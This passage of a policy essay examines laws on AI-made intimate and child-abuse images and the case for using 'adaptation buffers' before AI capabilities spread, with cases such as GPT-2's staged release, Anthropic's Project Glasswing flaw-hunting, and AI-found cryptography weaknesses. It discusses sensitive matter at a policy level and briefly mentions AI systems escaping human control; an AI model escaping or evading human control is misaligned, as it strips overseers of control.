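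The duty on ordinary platforms still works well when many people own an image model, because anyone who wants an audience has to post where the audience is. But victims have to send more requests, because a generator can produce a slightly different version of an image in seconds and a rule about copies doesn't cover the new version. Britain's Crime and Policing Act sets the same 48-hour limit and makes individuals who fail to comply criminally liable, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). It also requires platforms to prevent re-uploads, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Platforms can do this by comparing each upload with a list of known images, which catches copies and many near-copies but not a new fake of the same person.

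### Lawful images that platforms may remove

Free-speech groups object much more to the removal duty than to the criminal offence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had fought the encryption controls, warned before the Act passed that platforms would take down lawful material to be safe. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of this abuse and wanted the criminal offence, also had serious doubts about the removal duty.

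The penalties give platforms a reason to behave as the critics fear. Suppose that removing a lawful post costs a platform $1 in lost advertising and complaints, while ignoring a valid request costs $53,088. The platform would save money by removing the post unless it was more than 99.99% sure that the request was invalid. Even if the FTC penalized only one failure in a thousand, the platform would still remove anything with more than about a 2% chance of being unlawful. The Act also protects platforms from claims over removals made under its process, even if the image was lawful. American copyright law has a similar system, but unlike the Take It Down Act, it lets the person who posted the material send a counter-notice and makes people who knowingly send false notices liable for the damage.

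Critics also worry about who will use the law. In a speech to Congress in March 2025, Trump said he would use it for himself. The Act covers only intimate images, so a president can't use it to order a platform to remove a newspaper article, but the FTC chooses which platforms to pursue. Fuller's worry about selective enforcement applies here as much as to a ban on downloading.

Supporters can fairly reply that intimate images are a much narrower category than copyright. A moderator can see whether a picture is intimate, though not whether the person in it consented. Wrongly leaving an image up also usually does more harm than wrongly removing one. A fake can reach everyone at a school within an evening, while removing a lawful intimate picture for a week usually does little damage to public debate. But some intimate images are evidence of official abuse, and a harasser can use false requests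 to drive an adult performer's lawful work off a site. Congress could deal with most of these cases by penalizing knowingly false requests and giving the poster a quick appeal, without delaying the first removal.

### Tools with one purpose

The British Act also targets the tools, through two offences with different limits.

| | Generators of child abuse images | Generators of fake intimate images |
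|---|---|---|
| What the offence covers | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply |
| Which tools | Those made or adapted for creating such images | Those a reasonable person would consider to be for that use |
| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| Status | Not yet in force in late August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

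The first offence covers image models altered to produce child abuse images. These models were legal in Britain, although the images were not. According to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders take an ordinary image model, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of one child, and sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to have them removed, discovered a page linking to altered models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

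A model trained on images of a real child's abuse is an exception to the general point that model weights wrong nobody until someone uses them. Making the model already exploited that child, and each sale exploits the child again, so a ban on possessing it doesn't depend only on preventing later harm. Possession is also much better evidence of crime than owning lock picks is, because hardly anyone has an honest reason to have such a model, apart from people who test or investigate them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides defences for police work, the intelligence agencies and the media regulator Ofcom, and ministers can authorize other testers.

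The nudification offence covers a less clear-cut kind of tool. Ministers added it after Baroness Bertin proposed an amendment in the House of Lords (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). Under the reasonable-person test, a seller can't escape liability by labelling the app a swimwear editor. A supplier has a defence if it proves it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without consent. A company that runs its own service can do this by filtering requests. The developer of an open-weight model can do far less after publication, so it depends on a court agreeing that a general image model isn't "for use" as a nudification tool. The Home Office says it doesn't intend the child-image offence to punish AI developers, but that assurance doesn't cover the nudification offence.

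The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* separately exempts websites that merely store a banned tool. They commit no offence if they didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly once they found out. This rule is workable for download sites because they only have to act on reported files and need not test millions of them.

The supply offences mainly affect people who rely on a ready-made app, probably including most teenagers who make a fake image of a classmate. Foreign sellers are harder to prosecute, since the Act applies abroad only to British nationals and organizations.

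### What the counts of AI-made images can show

The Internet Watch Foundation has the best publicly available figures. Its analysts assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos across 2024 and 2025. They identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, which the Home Office describes as an increase of 26,385%. That implies there were 13 the year before, so the percentage is large mostly because the starting number was small. The rise is still strong evidence that convincing fake video, which was hard to make in 2024, had become easy to make by the end of 2025.

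Other units give a much smaller rise. The title of DSIT's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), a British government announcement, refers to reports more than doubling. A report is one webpage, which may hold a single image or many. In the same announcement, images showing children aged two or under rose from 5 to 92, while the counts for older children fell. Someone could therefore make the rise look alarming by quoting the videos or modest by quoting the webpages. There were 311,610 confirmed reports in total in 2025, up only 7%, so AI-made material is probably still a small part of what the analysts find.

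None of these numbers measures how many images people make. Analysts count only what they find offenders posting in places they can reach, so the numbers leave out images that stay on their makers' computers and depend partly on how hard the analysts look. Analysts may also miss more AI-made images as the images become more realistic.

The figures also can't show whether the new laws work. They end in 2025, before the British offences of creating fake images or supplying the tools took effect, and before the FTC began enforcing the removal duty. A rise in 2026 would not prove that the laws had failed either, since the tools are still improving and the new complaint systems will reveal more images. More useful measures would be how long a reported image stays online and how easily someone without technical skill can still find a working nudification app.

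### Images that never leave the house

A law against publishing an image doesn't apply if the maker never shows it to anyone, and in the United States the Constitution limits what else the government can do. The Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state can't punish someone merely for having obscene material at home, though it may ban the sale. Legally, obscenity is a narrow category of sexual material that is patently offensive by community standards and has no serious value. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court let states punish possession at home when the images show real children, because the ban protects those children and helps destroy the market. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on computer-made images that only appeared to show children. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law covering such images if they are obscene.

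Prosecutors applied that law to AI-made images in the case of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, which was one of the first of its kind in the United States. In 2024 they charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of children and sending some to a minor. They allege that he made the images with Stable Diffusion on his own laptop. The case began when Meta, which owns Instagram, reported his messages. The government conceded that the images showed no real child. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three, and the Seventh Circuit appeals court agreed on 25 August 2026 in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

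The government had offered four reasons for punishing possession, and the Seventh Circuit found that the Supreme Court had rejected all of them in 2002. Two were that offenders use such images to groom children and that the images encourage viewers to commit crimes. The Supreme Court answered that a government can't ban speech just because it may raise the chance of a later crime. The third reason was that the ban would shrink the market for images of real abuse. The Court found this somewhat implausible because, if the two kinds of image were interchangeable, few people would risk prosecution by abusing real children when a computer-made picture would do.

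The spread of a capability usually weakens the case for controlling it, but it strengthens the remaining reason for banning computer-made images of child abuse. When these images are indistinguishable from photographs, prosecutors struggle to prove that a photograph shows a real child, and investigators may spend their time searching for children who don't exist. The problem is small if one image in a hundred is AI-made, but if nine in ten are, most searches for an unidentified victim will be wasted. In 2002 the Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech. Justice Thomas wrote separately that he might think differently if technology ever made the laws against real abuse images unenforceable.

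Two of the three appeals judges asked the Supreme Court for new guidance, in a concurrence reprinted in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). They also argued, though the government had not, that demand for AI-made images might increase demand for real abuse images to train on, because researchers have found hundreds of real ones in a major data set used to train image models. If someone proved that link, the reasoning in *Osborne* would apply again. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of Generative AI* (Calvert, 2026) also calls for the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

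The court decided only whether the government could punish possession at home. As things stand, Anderegg can't go to prison for having the images on his laptop, but he is still charged with producing them there and could go to prison for that. People who get such images from someone else have even less protection. In CounselStack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, another appeals court upheld a conviction for receiving obscene drawn images of fictional children. For most of the years since *Stanley*, nearly everyone who possessed obscene material had first bought or received it, and the government could punish them for that. Someone with a home generator can now possess such material without buying or receiving it. The question also matters more than it would have a decade ago, because Kinsley (2026) found in *The Myth Revisited* that federal prosecutors now use obscenity law mainly alongside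 child pornography charges.

Images of real people are different even when they stay private. The Supreme Court noted in 2002 that altering an innocent picture of a real child affects that child's interests, and left the ban on such images in place. For images of adults, the American Act punishes only publication, while English law also punishes creation. The English rule has a sound basis, since the maker has used a person's likeness without consent and a private file can leak. But police will rarely learn of an unshared fake unless they are already searching the computer for another reason, so the offence can do little to stop people from making one at home.

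## Using the time before a capability spreads

A restriction on access to a new capability usually works only until substitutes arrive. It may still be worth having for the months before then, but its justification depends largely on how people use that time. The case for a law against publishing fake intimate images, by contrast, doesn't depend on how many people can make them.

### The case against lasting denial

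Some writers on AI safety want to keep the most dangerous capabilities from ever becoming widely available. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that could do catastrophic harm, and building in safeguards against misuse. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, also fears that terrorists could use AI to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, but she rejects their remedy because any given capability gets cheaper so quickly.

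Training the world's best AI model costs more every year, but matching the performance of an existing model gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading text model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If the price kept falling tenfold every two years, it would reach $4,600 after six. A government that wanted to stop people from training such a model could at first monitor a few dozen companies, but would eventually have to monitor hobbyists as well.

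Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would burden honest people more each year while preventing a smaller share of the harm, so a control that was worth the burden at the start would eventually stop being worth it.

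The argument doesn't apply to every control on AI. Toner thinks chip controls can still limit how many countries and companies build the enormous computing clusters that the newest models require. She also leaves out the danger that AI systems might escape human control, because people have much less experience adapting to that.

Toner argues that a danger remains even if a ban won't work, though opponents of restrictions often stop once they have shown that it won't. She proposes treating the lag between the best closed models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people already know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying publication, and testers can start it earlier by recognizing a dangerous capability sooner. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*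 (2025) similarly argues that export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up, and that the country has to decide how to use that time.

### What defenders can do with the delay

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most proposals for controlling advanced AI act on the first two steps. Adaptation means taking the spread as given and acting on the last three.

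Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff names and addresses off its website. Bernardi and colleagues call this avoidance, and they also count criminal penalties as avoidance because the threat of punishment deters some people. Defence includes training staff to recognize the emails and requiring a second person's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. Remedy reduces the damage after a break-in. For example, the company can plant false documents among the real ones so that the thief can't trust what he has stolen.

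Several older controls that survived the spread of a capability work this way. Redesigned banknotes are harder to counterfeit even for people who own good printers, and screening DNA orders makes an attack harder even for someone who knows the sequence. These measures don't depend on keeping the capability scarce, so a government can introduce them before it spreads and keep them afterwards.

Adaptation still takes planning. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which people assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it works. They want companies to release models in stages to allow time for this. But society took decades to act on the evidence about smoking, and they warn that some damage may become permanent before anyone responds.

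### Dangers that defenders may never catch up with

Biological weapons are the hardest case for Toner's approach. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but a vaccine campaign, as Amodei pointed out, takes years. Defenders also have to prepare for many viruses, while an attacker needs only one that works, so a six-month buffer might leave defenders almost as exposed as before.

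A delay can be worth having even if nobody uses it to prepare. Suppose a public capability carries a 2% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. Each year of delay then prevents 20,000 deaths on average, which would justify a heavy burden on researchers and companies. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who fear this kind of attack are unimpressed by evidence that a restriction will eventually fail.

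Toner concedes that a buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too difficult, especially if several new dangers arrive within a few years. But she objects that a government can't get a longer delay just by needing one. If a model that helps people make a virus will run on a gaming computer in two years, keeping it from people in the fifth year would mean inspecting private computers, and inspectors would still miss some copies.

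She also points to protections that don't depend on knowing which virus is coming. Governments can stockpile masks, improve disease monitoring, and pay for vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Intrusive enforcement is hard to justify if these measures would greatly reduce the deaths from an attack, and much easier to justify if they would barely help, although a government would then owe the public a frank account of what enforcement involved. Nobody knows how well the measures would work against a designed virus.

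The two sides may be closer than their slogans make them sound. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay publication by a year or two and give defenders a head start.

### The chance that defenders finish first

Commey gives a formula for the value of a head start. Selected defenders receive an AI model now, and everyone else gets it on a planned date. The defenders gain a real lead only if they finish putting protection in place before that date and before attackers find a substitute elsewhere. The probability is

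Pr = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If μ is 2.5 a year, defenders need 4.8 months on average to finish.

The formula is the rate at which defenders finish at time *t*, μe^(−μ*t*), multiplied by the chance that attackers still have no substitute, e^(−λ*t*), and integrated from 0 to τ. The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders win if the head start has no set end. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one side has finished by τ.

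Suppose attackers need 5.5 months on average, the middle of AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months for hacking. Then λ is about 2.18 a year.

| Length of the head start | Defenders who need 4.8 months on average (μ = 2.5) | Defenders who need two years on average (μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 37% | 9% |
| 6 months | 48% | 14% |
| 1 year | 53% | 17% |
| No set end | 53% | 19% |

Extending the head start beyond six months adds very little for the faster defenders, because by then one side has usually finished. Doubling their speed would raise the bottom figure from 53% to 70%. Doubling the time attackers need would have the same effect, but defenders have much more influence over their own speed. Commey therefore recommends tying a head start to milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of widely used open-source software.

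Several steps in this calculation are assumptions. Commey chose both values of μ as illustrations rather than measuring them. The 5.5-month figure is a lag between model releases, not the time any particular attacker needs.

The formula also treats a substitute as equally likely to appear on any day. If an open model always arrived exactly 5.5 months after the start, the faster defenders would finish before it 68% of the time instead of 53%, and the slower ones 20% instead of 19%.

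Finally, it treats the defenders as a single organization. Suppose ten hospitals work independently at the faster rate. On average about five will be ready when the attackers find their substitute, but the chance that all ten will be ready is about 12%. A blackmailer who doesn't care which hospital to attack can therefore usually find one that isn't ready.

### GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It announced the model and published a small version in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full version in November, 264 days after the announcement by Commey's count. OpenAI used the time to work with outside researchers on possible misuse and to build a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's output. It reported no strong evidence of misuse.

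The two Brown students spent roughly $50,000 on cloud computing to replicate GPT-2 and published their replica in August, about six months after the announcement. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a comparable model for $672, and by early 2026 his nanochat project could match GPT-2 for less than $100. To keep GPT-2 restricted now, a government would have to stop anyone with $100 from training an equivalent model.

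OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably prevented little harm, since the feared flood of fake news didn't follow its release. The delay did give researchers a chance to study a capability before it became common. But the detector for GPT-2's text was of limited use, because OpenAI considered it too inaccurate to rely on alone and better generators soon replaced GPT-2.

### Project Glasswing

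The largest deliberate attempt to use a buffer, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic judged that no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release of Claude Mythos Preview, so it gave the model to about 50 organizations that maintain important software and asked them to find and repair software flaws. On 2 June it announced about 150 more participants (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

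Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after one month the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into a release. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, based on Anthropic's survey of some of the partners. Nobody publishes how many of these the partners have fixed.

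Progress is easier to follow in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and which Anthropic scanned itself. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, or 6%, as of 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early flaws would still have had no known patch five months later.

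That corresponds to a rate of about 1.1 a year, which in Commey's formula gives defenders roughly a one-in-three chance of finishing first. The true rate could be higher, because some early reports were probably not real flaws and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But it could also be lower, because a published patch protects nobody until people install it. Anthropic also gave an average of two weeks for patching a serious flaw in May, but that figure can't include the flaws that nobody had yet patched.

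The security company VulnCheck gives a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only 217 fixes and complains that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months while recording 15 more fixes. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that 217 counts only the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while 629 includes every patch Anthropic knows of. Both have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Cornelißen's firm runs a rival search for them.

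They agree that maintainers are overloaded. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from one Anthropic scanner. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Cornelißen says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws his firm reported, and he credits the checks his firm makes before reporting. A head start is therefore worth more if the developer also pays people to check findings and write patches.

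VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and doubts that the rest are much use to them. But the figure could also be low because the program is working. The rise in findings marked as duplicates, from two on 8 September to 1,670 on 2 November, is more worrying. Some of the rise may be bookkeeping, but if other people keep finding the same flaws, attackers can too.

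The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputed that Mythos found flaws better than other models and objected that Anthropic expected the public to trust its account. Later browser tests by outside institutes did show a large gap between the leading American models and open ones. Anthropic has published a digital fingerprint of each finding on its list, so others can check later that it hasn't changed the details.

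Anthropic had said that a general release of Mythos-level models would depend on better safeguards, and it put the filtered Fable 5 on sale on 9 June for that reason, not because defenders had finished their work. This was less than three months after it had limited access to a handful of organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Apart from the breach that led to the June order, the filters kept most of the hacking ability out of public reach. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August, less than five months after Glasswing began, and the buffer for that ability was largely over.

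Anthropic has since widened access for defenders through an October program with three levels for vetted security teams. In a test of 50 hacking tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for teams doing purely defensive work, and none for teams authorized to test systems by attacking them. As open models improve, it becomes harder to justify denying other defenders the capabilities available to the last group, though filters on ordinary accounts still deter opportunists.

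### The PHP patches of October 2026

A head start can also fail because word leaks. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Its developers issued emergency patches on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), but word had leaked before the patches were ready. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Limiting access was a defence in the terms of Bernardi and colleagues, but it left ordinary readers with less access.

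By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks. The secrecy and the rapid response may have worked, or attackers may have been slower than people feared.

Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compares the episode to a flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in 2008 in the system that translates website names into network addresses. Software makers secretly prepared patches for that flaw together, and details leaked about two weeks before Kaminsky planned to explain it. Moussouris expects many more cases in which several organizations must coordinate a repair, because more people are now using AI to examine the same basic software.

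Secrecy of this kind is easy to defend while developers write a patch, since it burdens almost nobody and has an obvious end. But attackers can study the published patch to find the flaw, so defenders and attackers don't work independently of each other, as Commey's formula assumes they do. Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. With models like Mythos, the dangerous period may be the days between a patch's release and its installation.

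### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography on which internet users rely. Nobody can patch a flaw of this kind, so users have to switch to different cryptography. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithms, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they won't publish their methods.

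They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected because they use different mathematics. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to these standards in several years. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with the most important systems.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use, so publishing the methods helped researchers and endangered nobody. A sensible rule is to withhold a method when live systems depend on the mathematics it breaks, and to publish it otherwise.

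Outsiders still have to trust the companies and the government about how serious the danger is, as they had to trust officials about foreign encryption in the 1990s. This time there is some independent confirmation. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, agreed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

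The secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, without saying whether they were the same ones, and warned that "American labs are not the only research labs." Announcing that weaknesses exist also encourages others to search for them, but without the announcement, few organizations would have hurried to change their systems. If rivals needed 5.5 months on average, an organization that takes two years to switch would have only the 19% chance in the table of finishing first. The 5.5-month figure comes from hacking, however, and mathematical discoveries may spread at a very different speed.

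Withholding the methods is justified while banks, hospitals and governments are still switching their systems. But researchers will eventually need the methods to check whether similar attacks work elsewhere, and secrecy will protect nobody if someone else publishes an equivalent attack first. The companies should therefore say what would lead them to publish, such as a given share of critical systems having switched or another group's discovery becoming public.
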